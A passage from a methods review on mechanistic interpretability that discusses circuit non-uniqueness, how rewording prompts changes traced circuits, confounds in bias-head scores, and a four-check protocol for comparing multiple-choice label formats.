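Even perfect data and measurements wouldn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many parts of this network computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each part allowed several interpretations of what its neurons do.

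They also tested the opposite approach of starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Both algorithms they tried passed every intervention test, each in several parts of the network. DAS, which *MIB* used to locate the position and letter of the right option, also takes this approach. Its success is evidence that a model's behaviour fits the two-step description, but other descriptions might fit as well.

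These networks are tiny, and a large model doing a harder task might allow fewer explanations. The copying study suggests that the problem persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a model with interchangeable circuits may contain several routes that can replace one another, or it may have one broad route, with each search finding a different part of it. To distinguish these, we would have to ablate each circuit separately and see whether the others still work.

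### How far rewording changes a circuit

Feldhus and colleagues give a useful example of how to judge an overlap. They retraced the circuits for their rating prompts after rewording the instructions, then again after also renaming the fields, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table shows how much the new circuits overlapped with the original when they kept the top 200 connections.

| Model | Task | Instruction reworded | Fields renamed too |
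|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammar | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entailment | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grammar | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Similarity | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Entailment | 0.54 | 0.44 |

For comparison, the researchers report overlaps of 0.65 to 0.80 for circuits traced on two halves of the same data, 0.24 to 0.49 for different judging tasks, and at most 0.05 for random connections. In Qwen, rewording the instruction therefore changes the circuit about as much as switching to the other half of the data does. Renaming the fields lowers some overlaps to the range for different tasks, even though the texts and the question stay the same. Changing the labels in a multiple-choice question might have a similar effect.

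The range for split halves seems too high for one of these cases. For Gemma on grammar, the researchers' own split-half overlap was 0.35 with 100 connections, while the circuits for the original and reworded prompts had an overlap of 0.56 at the same size. Circuits from two formats can't really be more alike than circuits from the same format. The overlap between wordings was probably higher because both used the same texts, and more of them than each half contained. A fair comparison would use different texts for each wording, as the split-half test does for each half.

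### What a head's score measures

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* shows that the prompt itself can easily determine a head's score. The bias in its title is social bias, such as answering that men are more trustworthy than women, not a preference for the letter A or the first option. The paper examines a method that scores heads separately on biased and unbiased replies, then removes the heads that score highly only on the biased ones.

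In Qwen-2.5-7B, the map of these scores had a correlation of −0.95 with a map based only on the length of the replies. This and several other correlational checks suggested that the heads responded to length. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* then reports an experiment that asked the same questions with four prompts, including one that requested long replies and one that requested short ones. With the short-reply prompt, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores. Across all the replies, which prompt the model received explained 64%. The prompts differed in both wording and the kind of reply they requested, so we don't know which difference mattered.

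Comparing scores between two multiple-choice formats carries the same risk. A head may score higher with numbers than with letters because the prompts are worded differently, even if its role in choosing an option hasn't changed. More correlational checks won't fix this if they share that confound. Researchers have to vary the wording and the labels separately.

The study also shows why one random control isn't enough. Qwen gave biased answers to 76% of the questions without any intervention. Removing random heads from the same layers as the selected ones gave rates from 64% to 100%, depending on which heads were drawn. As a positive control, the study used the opposite criterion and removed heads that scored high only on unbiased replies. This changed 21 answers across two models, all from unbiased to biased, so the procedure could detect an effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one set of selected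 heads seemed to reduce bias by 13 points, but 31% of the replies became impossible to classify. Multiple-choice experiments also need a separate count of replies that aren't valid labels.

### Comparing two multiple-choice formats

Suppose we want to know whether a model uses the same components with the labels A to D as with 1 to 4. We should choose questions that it answers correctly in both formats, and change the same thing between base and source prompts in both, such as the position of the right option. Otherwise the circuits may differ because of errors or because the patches test different information. The comparison then needs four checks:

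1. **Split-half ceiling.** Divide the questions into two random halves and trace a circuit for each format on each half. Compare the letter circuit from one half with the number circuit from the other, and with the letter circuit from the other. Repeat this with new splits, and do the same for numbers.
2. **Random baseline.** Draw at least ten random circuits of the same size, with components from the same layers, and measure their overlap and faithfulness.
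3. **Transfer both ways.** Test the letter circuit on new questions with numbers, and the number circuit on new questions with letters. Keep only the selected connections.
4. **Known positive control.** Run the whole procedure on a case where other evidence shows that the model uses two mechanisms.

For the third check, let $f_{L \to N}$ be the faithfulness of the letter circuit on number prompts, $f_{N \to N}$ that of the number circuit, and $f_{\text{random}}$ the average for random circuits on the same prompts. A simple score is:

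$$T_{L \to N} = \frac{f_{L \to N} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{N \to N} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

If these values are 0.84, 0.90 and 0.05, the score is (0.84 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.93. The letter circuit would then do nearly everything the number circuit does on these prompts.

| Overlap between formats | Transfer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As high as within one format | High both ways | No sign of a difference |
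| Lower | High both ways | Interchangeable circuits |
| Lower | Low both ways | The formats depend on different connections |
| Lower | High one way only | One circuit is more complete, or one format needs an extra step |

The last case occurs in practice. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rare words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. Testing in only one direction could have suggested that the circuits are interchangeable or that they are specialised, depending on the direction.

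High transfer shows that the same connections are enough in both formats, but not that they carry the same information. The heads behind function vectors could pass this test even though their outputs differ between formats. To test whether the information is the same, researchers also have to copy activations from one format to the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this between frequency bands, and the copied vector produced the expected word at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters. However, they copied it at the layer where this worked best. That layer was often close to the end of the network, where the vector may already contain the finished answer.

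For the positive control, researchers could compare prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after, but the methods that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in these two cases partly overlap, so it's unclear how much the components should differ. A cleaner control would be a small model trained on two rules: output the label printed beside the right option, or ignore the labels and output a memorised code for that option's position. Researchers could first use ablation to confirm that the model uses different components for the two rules.

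None of the multiple-choice experiments described so far combines all four checks. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested transfer between tasks and used random controls. Gupta and colleagues did the same, but for types of cue rather than answer formats. Lieberum and colleagues tested transfer in one direction only, from the labels A, B, C and D to other labels.

Among the studies of answer format, Feldhus and colleagues come closest to including all four checks. They measured split-half overlap, used random baselines and copied activations in both directions, but they did not include a case where two formats are known to use different components. Their task also involves no symbol binding. The copying study includes all four checks, but it did not test models on choosing between options.
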